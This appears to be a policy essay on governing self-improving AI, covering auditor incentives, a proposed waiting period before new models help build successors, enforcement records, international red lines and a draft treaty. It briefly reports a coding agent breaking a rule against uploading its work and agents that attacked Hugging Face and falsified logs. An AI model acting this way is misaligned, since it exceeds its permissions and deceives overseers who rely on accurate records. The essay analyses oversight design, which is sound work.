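How much this matters depends on the auditor's other clients and on the chance that the state notices. Suppose an auditor has five clients, each of which pays $5 million a year, and reporting a serious breach by one of them raises the chance that this client leaves from 10% to 50%. Reporting the breach then reduces the auditor's expected annual fees by 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million.

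Now suppose the state withdraws an auditor's licence for a year if it catches a lenient report. The auditor would lose $25 million, so honesty pays if the state catches more than 8% of such reports (2 ÷ 25). An auditor with only one client would lose just $5 million, so the state would have to catch more than 40%. These figures are invented, but they show why a small market is a problem. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an auditor that specialises in them may depend heavily on one or two clients.

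Illinois does not currently license auditors, so it cannot punish a lenient one by withdrawing its licence. Its officials are also unlikely to catch lenient audits, because they have to look for them in reports that the developer has redacted. California's register will provide a penalty from 2029, but SB 813 does not require anyone to use an auditor, so a company that dislikes strict auditors can go without one.

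Reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict, because their business depends on credibility and a scandal could destroy it. But credit rating agencies, which were chosen and paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, also had reputations to protect, and before 2008 they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed.

The remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. A state could assign each developer an auditor from a list of qualified firms for several years, and have a second firm repeat part of the audit using the same unredacted evidence. The state would need expertise to compile the list, but compiling it is easier than writing every technical standard. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering SB 315, and it could collect audit fees the same way.

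## A proposed waiting period before a new model may help build the next

The audit laws require developers to describe their precautions, but none limits how soon a company may use a new model to help build its successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a limit on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the law he outlines, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

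### The five principles

Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His November essay asks for legislation with five elements, most of which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes at length:

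1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test and audit frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access.
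4. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" may not help to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency can extend this period substantially.
5. If a model reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security, the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

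The waiting period is the only one of these measures that would slow research even if nobody had found a problem. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI writing code for filtering data, which companies have allowed for years, to each model building the next without human intervention or understanding. He wants a rule that sets a limit between these extremes and gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

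### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt if Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

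| Question | Anthropic's 14-day trial | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | Anthropic | Congress |
| Who checks? | Anthropic, though METR's embedded team might notice a breach | Government testers, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators |
| Who can stop the system? | Anthropic | Anthropic or the government |
| Who can change the rule? | Anthropic | Congress, and an agency can lengthen the wait |

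The 14-day trial is short for an outside evaluation because it includes 10 working days. Under evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A 60-day wait would include about 43 working days.

Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wants to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei writes that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, although that number means little unless we know how serious the issues were.

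As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 share filing that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month".

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the partisan site Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic can lose much of its lead over a rival in six weeks, but smaller research projects continue during the delay and the postponed training run can use their discoveries.

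### How many generations fit into a year

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes self-improvement as a chain in which one AI system creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. If each generation needs its predecessor's help, takes *T* days to build and must then wait *W* days before helping with the next, the number of generations in a year is at most

365 ÷ (T + W)

| Wait | 30 days to build | 90 days to build | 180 days to build |
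|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 14 days | 8.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 60 days | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 90 days | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The same wait has a larger effect when models take less time to build. A 60-day wait removes a quarter of the generations if each takes 180 days to build, but two thirds if each takes 30. Even if AI could build its successor in an hour, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The comparison is fair in this simple model, because the wait slows development less when it is already slow and limits how fast it can become.

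Real companies can get around that ceiling because they can still use their older models. Suppose a company needs 30 days to build a model with its newest system's help, and research with the previous system goes 80% as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company can build the next model with the older system in 30 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5 days. The rule then delays the next model by 7.5 days instead of 60. A similar workaround would have been possible with the Darwin Gödel Machine, since older agents in its archive could still produce new ones.

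Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of rapid AI progress to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The 126-day delay is about two waiting periods, whereas ten would add up to 600 days if each of ten generations had to wait for the one before it. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

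Lifland's own results are similar. He projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. His estimates use the same model of AI progress as Gould and Bostock's, so their agreement is weak evidence that either set is right.

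In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, his waiting period would add a few months. He could answer that the agency can extend the wait and that the other four principles would also slow development. The wait also lets people examine each model before it influences the next, a benefit not counted in the total delay.

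The formula counts generations but does not measure how much each one improves. If a company replaces twelve models a year that each gain one point on some index with three that each gain four, its annual progress stays at 12 points. Gains that large may be difficult with only older models to help. But if the company succeeds, each new model will differ more from anything its staff have studied, so they will need the time for study more.

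### What enforcement would need

Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy, wrote 12 days before Amodei's essay that "no one knows" what pacing AI development means or how it would work in practice. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he warns that unless people develop a workable mechanism now, policymakers will later resort to a flawed one. According to Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan for keeping AI under human control needs a cap on the rate of progress, but Barak knows of no good way to set one. Amodei's waiting period is simpler to state than a cap because it is measured in days, but enforcing it would still require several difficult definitions.

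The first question is what counts as a significantly more capable model. If the threshold were 5 points on a capability index, a company could train four models in a row, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 16 points without triggering a wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

The regulator would also have to choose the measure. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this could help to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model has been through pretraining only. Companies would find it harder to train for base-model perplexity than for a coding benchmark, but it leaves out gains from later reinforcement learning or from the software around the model. The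 Darwin Gödel Machine improved without retraining its model, so a rule that applies only to newly trained models would not have covered its gains.

The rule also needs to define when the waiting period starts. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training. A company could start using an almost finished version a week before training ends, or keep training a model in small steps so that no single date marks the end. A stricter rule would start the waiting period when a version first crosses the capability threshold and ban its use in capability research from that moment.

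Someone must also separate safety research from capability research. Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that work on alignment and on the inner workings of models can also make them more capable. Anthropic's current alignment work, for example, includes changes to its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data, which also affect what a model can do. If a new Claude helped repair a faulty coding environment, the next Claude might cheat less and write better code. Anthropic could honestly classify that work as either safety or capability research, and it has a commercial reason to call it safety.

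A narrower exemption would cover named projects that someone outside the research teams had approved in advance. The company could use the results immediately to monitor or secure existing models, but not to train a more capable one until the waiting period ended. The restriction would slow some useful safety research, so the regulator would need a way to grant exceptions quickly.

Even clear definitions would be useless without records of what the new model did. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay does not provide for anyone to log which jobs used the model during the 14 days, or to publish such a log. At a minimum, the records would have to show:

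- which version of the model ran, when and for whom
- which project it worked on, and under which exemption
- where its output went, including any text or code that later entered the training of another model

The last item matters because the new model could contribute to the research indirectly. It could write a large set of solved problems during an exempt project, and an older model could use them to help train the successor. This would not show up in a log that recorded only who had opened the new model.

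With technical barriers, the waiting period would rely less on records. The developer behind Tech Trenches reports that one of his coding agents twice broke a written rule against uploading its work, and he concludes that such rules are only requests unless software enforces them. Anthropic has begun to require its most sensitive training and other model use to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. If it kept new models on such a cluster and let only approved safety projects connect to it, staff could not break the waiting period by accident. Manheim and Homewood would call this barrier control, as distinct from the oversight that records provide. The company could still remove the barrier, so someone outside it would have to read the records.

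That reader should work from the original logs, because a company can prepare a separate version for outsiders. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside a separate framework it wrote to comply with California's law. He expects that a company could also write a risk assessment that meets a legal requirement but reveals little. METR's embedded team at Anthropic is well placed to read the logs, but an evaluator who finds a breach also needs to be able to report it to an agency that can impose a penalty.

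### The argument for acting before an intelligence explosion

Two months before Amodei's essay, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) made a broader case for public control over automated research. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity.

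The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI research accelerating until years of progress take months or less. Today a few thousand people work on frontier AI research. Companies can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, according to GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* These AI systems would then help build better successors.

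Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call *r*. Roughly speaking, *r* is above 1 if doubling the research effort more than doubles the research capacity of the resulting AI systems, so each round of improvement makes the next one faster. If *r* is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and the loop fades. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news article by 董, explains that Chan and colleagues cite studies of three areas of AI research with central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9. If research were fully automated and such returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

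At that speed, a 60-day wait would hold a model back for the equivalent of 20 months of progress at today's pace. People would have far more reason to examine the model first, but the company would also gain far more by breaking the rule.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before such an acceleration begins. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they propose auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI does, how fast it advances, how companies divide their research spending and where they let AI make high-stakes research decisions. They also propose limiting how quickly capabilities grow and monitoring risky experiments, with the power to stop them.

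The main uncertainty is whether past returns to research will continue. The authors accept that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Policymakers can require reports without settling this question, because reports would be useful either way and take little effort. A strict limit on growth in capabilities is harder to justify on uncertain evidence, because it would delay benefits such as new medicines even if no explosion was coming.

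### Should the law restrict AI that people still direct?

Ball favors a different rule, which distinguishes weak from strong recursion. He supports laws around the world against strong recursion, in which AI develops its own successors, but opposes a ban on weak recursion, in which AI helps with research that people direct. He also supports embedded evaluators, audits and the disclosure of worrying incidents.

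Ball's best argument is that restricting such research would also weaken defences. AI companies rely on increasingly capable models to watch other agents, secure their systems and study alignment. Better models might also produce new drugs and materials, or find software weaknesses that hostile states already know about. Ball wrote before Amodei's November essay and argued against a ban, so he may find a temporary restriction with a safety exemption easier to accept.

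His distinction is hard to rely on because an inspector may be unable to see when one kind of recursion becomes the other. Researchers could keep formally approving every experiment after they had stopped understanding the reasons for it. The speed-up METR measured also suggests that weak recursion alone can leave outsiders less time to react. A waiting period avoids the inspection problem because it applies no matter who chose the experiments. But it would also delay harmless uses, such as a researcher asking the new model to tidy some code, unless the law exempted them.

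### Common standards and the companies that want them

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they want limits on how far superintelligent systems can exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. They also want common industry standards, so that a company that takes longer to test and secure its systems does not fall behind faster rivals.

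Requiring every company to wait addresses a weakness of voluntary waits. OpenAI says its pause in September hurt its competitive position. If one of two equally matched companies waits 60 days and the other does not, the first falls up to 60 days behind. If both must wait, neither gains an advantage, and each has less reason to cheat as long as it can trust that the other is complying.

But as Tech Trenches points out, Altman and Brockman set no numerical threshold or timetable and name no body to enforce the limits. Standards that need every company's agreement may also be only as strict as the least cautious company will accept. Amodei's answer is legislation. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

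Anthropic's record in Congress gives reason to doubt how hard it will push for this. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agrees with much of the essay but says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted did none of what Amodei now recommends, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Under that bill, a draft of which leaked in October, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part.

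Amodei has promised to make advocating for his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

### Who checks the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan has a single point of failure. Amodei writes at length about aligning AI, but Le Pogam says he writes nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out newcomers.

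The point about officials is sound, because an agency with discretion over the wait could extend it for a company that had annoyed the government, or cut it short for a company with friends there. Amodei partly anticipates this. He wants a well-defined process for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and he would keep state laws and liability as separate checks. Lifland doubts that contested judgements can be avoided, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

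Congress could further limit the agency's discretion by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for every extension, making each extension expire after 90 days unless the agency renews it, and letting both the company and outside groups challenge the decision in court. The courts would then also have a say in whether the agency had applied the rule properly.

The danger to newcomers depends on the rule. Mandatory audits and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its budget than of Anthropic's. The waiting period may instead help newcomers. If it applied only to models that push the frontier forward, a company still catching up could use its newest model immediately while the leader waited.

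### A ban instead of a wait

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar consider even a slower AI race too dangerous. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Common Dreams quotes Sanders comparing the race to a car heading for a cliff, whose driver should brake rather than merely slow down.

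Supporters of a ban argue that a delay helps only if people use the time to solve the problem, and nobody knows how long that will take. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, case-by-case review could let companies continue dangerous work with official approval.

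Their criticism applies more to the government's power to block individual models than to the waiting period, which starts automatically without anyone having to judge whether a model is dangerous. But an agency that must decide whether to extend the wait lacks the same knowledge. Lifland thinks waiting periods are promising and wants longer ones, along with caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap also requires no judgement about how dangerous a particular model is.

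A ban would be hard to define too, because AI already exceeds people at some intellectual tasks and fails at others. The law would have to specify which tasks count and who runs the tests. A ban would also give up whatever benefits a safe superintelligence could bring. Amodei further objects that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

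Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, leaving disagreement over whether AI's benefits justify the risk and whether anyone can build it safely. Amodei asserts that the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, even if ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is right that the United States could slow down without losing it. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

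## Agreements between states on self-improving AI

A national law binds only the companies within that country's reach, so some scientists want common rules for all countries. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing under the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on catastrophic risks. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield among those who attended. The participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five things no AI system should do or be able to do. Under the first, an AI must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to successor models as well as agents that edit their own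 code.

### What would count as approval

The Beijing statement does not define "approval." The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers approved each run but not the changes that agents made during it. The experiment respected the red line if approving a run is enough, but if a person must approve each change, every new agent crossed it. "Assistance" is just as unclear, because the researchers supplied the computers and tests but did none of the rewriting.

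People still direct the research at Anthropic, so Claude's work on its successors seems to stay within the red line. Unless approval requires understanding, this would be true even if staff approved every change without understanding any of them. The words "be able to" support a stricter reading, under which an agent that can change its own code violates the red line even if it always asks first. A developer would then have to make unapproved changes technically impossible.

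The statement also leaves open whether the person who approves can work for the operator. It does propose outside checks, under which governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. International auditors would then assess each country's regulations, and the country's access to global markets would depend on the result. This could pressure even a company that keeps its best model in-house, because its other products might lose foreign customers. But the scientists could not bind any government.

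### The letter and the talks

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison, more than 1,200 people signed it, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

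The Beijing statement would forbid unapproved self-improvement at any speed, while the letter is about the pace of self-improvement. The letter does not yet ask anyone to slow down, only to prepare, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, its argument is that no single company or country can slow down alone. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. That probably made it easier for executives to sign, since it committed their companies to nothing.

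Two months later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's state news agency calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. According to InfoCom, it also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

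Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described larger ambitions in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where President Trump was due to meet Xi, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

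The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting of November 19 differently:

- **China.** Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary also promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.
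- **United States.** Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No major military operation should start without a person involved, he told CNBC, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

In these accounts, neither government mentions a limit on automated AI research or reports a separate session of the dialogue. The American version would not affect a company's research. The Chinese version is broad enough to include self-modifying systems, but it states only an aim and sets no rule. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military promise.

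The incident channel could be useful sooner. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. But each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Several US states require such reports, but the reports go to state agencies. A government also cannot pass on a warning that a company has missed, so a working channel would probably not have given earlier notice of the attack on Hugging Face.

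### A draft treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely be catastrophic. Its Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

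The draft limits the number of computing operations in a training run:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval, monitoring and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The prohibition starts at 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. The main limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the threshold in the Illinois law. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, already took about four times the main limit.

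Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or about 10²² in a week. They would need two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a large training run.

Limits on computing power weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). If automated research doubled the pace, so that the requirement fell to a ninth each year, the same drop would take about two years. A single discovery can also cut the requirement sharply. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut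 it about sevenfold, equivalent to about two years of progress at the estimated rate.

The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or that makes cheating harder to detect. For example, a method for training one model across many small, hidden clusters would make cheating harder to detect. The draft exempts safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

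The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a gap in the draft treaty's definitions. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. An agent that rewrites only its surrounding software does no training in this sense, so neither the computing limits nor the list of approved techniques would apply to it. Only the draft's research ban or its general prohibition on developing superintelligence could cover such an agent.

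### Inspections and disputes under the draft

A new technical body would track chips, check how their owners use them and monitor research. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence, so neither would have to trust the technical body completely.

The technical body's director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The council would decide by consensus, which protects each country from rules it has not accepted. But the council also approves challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that another country finds suspicious, so the article on its powers, read literally, would let either country block an inspection of itself. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons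 Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. That rule would work badly in a council of two, which is a good reason to admit more members.

Parties would also commit to a process for settling disputes, so that they do not resort too quickly to the draft's "Protective Actions". Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. However, a two-member council that needs consensus cannot rule against either member. If the United States accused China of a serious breach and China denied it, only negotiation and pressure would remain.

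A government can act faster within its own borders. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls. Under a treaty, a government willing to stop one of its companies could use such existing powers.

### Why self-improvement is hard to verify

A large training run needs thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers and a lot of electricity. But the evidence of self-improvement is inside a company, in its code, experimental results and records of what its models did. The Darwin Gödel Machine trained no model, and to an outside observer, running it would look like any firm's use of a coding agent. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is one of the main difficulties in verifying a treaty.

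Chip counts set an upper limit on what a country can train, but the count has to be nearly complete. If inspectors can account for 95,000 of a country's 100,000 H100s, the missing 5,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three days at full speed. Inspectors also can't tell from a count what the other 95,000 are being used for.

The draft would have on-site inspectors determine whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, and whether an approved training run uses only approved techniques. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done banned research, even if inspectors never found out where. But when chips are running an existing model, inspectors may be unable to tell whether it is being used to serve customers or to design its successor.

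Inspectors could answer that question from usage records, which a domestic waiting period would also need. But the operator produces these records, and its AI may be able to alter them. VOA reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Foreign inspectors who read detailed records would also learn how a rival builds its models, and Scher and colleagues list such leaks among the drawbacks of their plan.

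Whistleblowers can reveal a project's purpose and the existence of a secret site, which none of the other methods does reliably. The draft treaty relies on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Automation weakens that safeguard by reducing the number of people a project needs. If each member of a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 1,000 people has a 99% chance of being exposed that year, while one with 20 people and many AI agents has a 10% chance.

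Scher and colleagues accept that an AI able to automate much of AI development would require limits on running models as well as training them, which would be more invasive. They want the treaty in force before such an AI exists. Whether today's models already qualify is debatable, but if research at Anthropic has doubled in pace mostly because of AI, there may be little time left for a treaty without limits on running models. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that rapid automated progress could also lead governments to miss new threats until it is too late to coordinate a response.

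### What if a rival cheats?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each gains by continuing whatever the other does. States have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips.

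An agreement can be worth signing even if verification would miss some violations, as long as detection is likely enough to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a secret project is worth 10 units to a state, and being caught would cost it 40 units in lost trade and sanctions. The expected loss exceeds the gain once the chance of detection is above 25%. Four methods that each have a 10% chance of exposing the project would be enough if they work independently, because their combined chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the same secrecy defeats all four, the combined chance stays close to 10%, and the state still expects to gain by cheating.

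The sceptic's best reply is that the project could be worth 1,000 units rather than 10 if the first country to build superintelligence gains a lasting military and economic advantage. A penalty of 40 would then fail to deter a country even if detection were certain, and detection would help only if it came early enough for other countries to stop the project. This objection assumes that a hidden project could get that far unnoticed and that its builders could control the result. MIRI denies the second assumption. A government that agreed with MIRI would see nothing to gain from building superintelligence first, but it might still cheat if it believed its rival disagreed.

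The nuclear precedent supports both sides. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Partial success was valuable because the world could survive a few more nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so they would count the same record on superintelligence as a failure.

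Rewarding restraint also requires offering something the other side wants. IDAIS proposes market access, and the MIRI draft would let only members own or operate large numbers of AI chips. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in other countries. Washington could offer to lift such restrictions in return for inspections, but Bessent says China is ordering few of the H200 chips it can still buy under licence while it tries to build its own. If China succeeds, the offer will lose value, and inspectors would have to track a second supply of chips that the United States does not control.

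## Rules written by the public or by the agents themselves

Besides governments, the public or AI agents themselves could write rules for AI systems. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot, and the project produced a trained model. In 2026 two researchers designed an economy in which AI agents would make their own laws. By April of that year, their project had produced only the design and a small pilot.

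### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method that relies on a written list of principles called the constitution. During training, a grader model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better. As of 2023, Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles themselves. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) acknowledges that this gave the company an outsized role in selecting Claude's values.

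The organisers of the experiment recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country in age, gender, income and geography. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they admitted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in an unscreened pilot had sent in confused or off-topic statements.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then turned the votes into a text:

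1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.
2. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by its support in both groups.
3. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
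4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The score multiplies the share of each group that agrees with a statement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

In practice a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. Suppose 90% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement. Group A was nearly twice as large, so about 76% of all participants agree. But the score is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so the statement fails. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.74 and the statement passes.

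*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority only if its members vote alike on many questions and so form a group of their own. Suppose 5% of participants use screen readers, are spread evenly across both groups, and oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, about 0.90, and passes easily. The actual participants adopted a principle on accessibility for people with disabilities, but the scoring method did not guarantee this.

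### How the two models compared

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and it described good behaviour more often than behaviour to avoid. The researchers trained one small model on each text and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Model trained on the public's text | Model trained on Anthropic's text |
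|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
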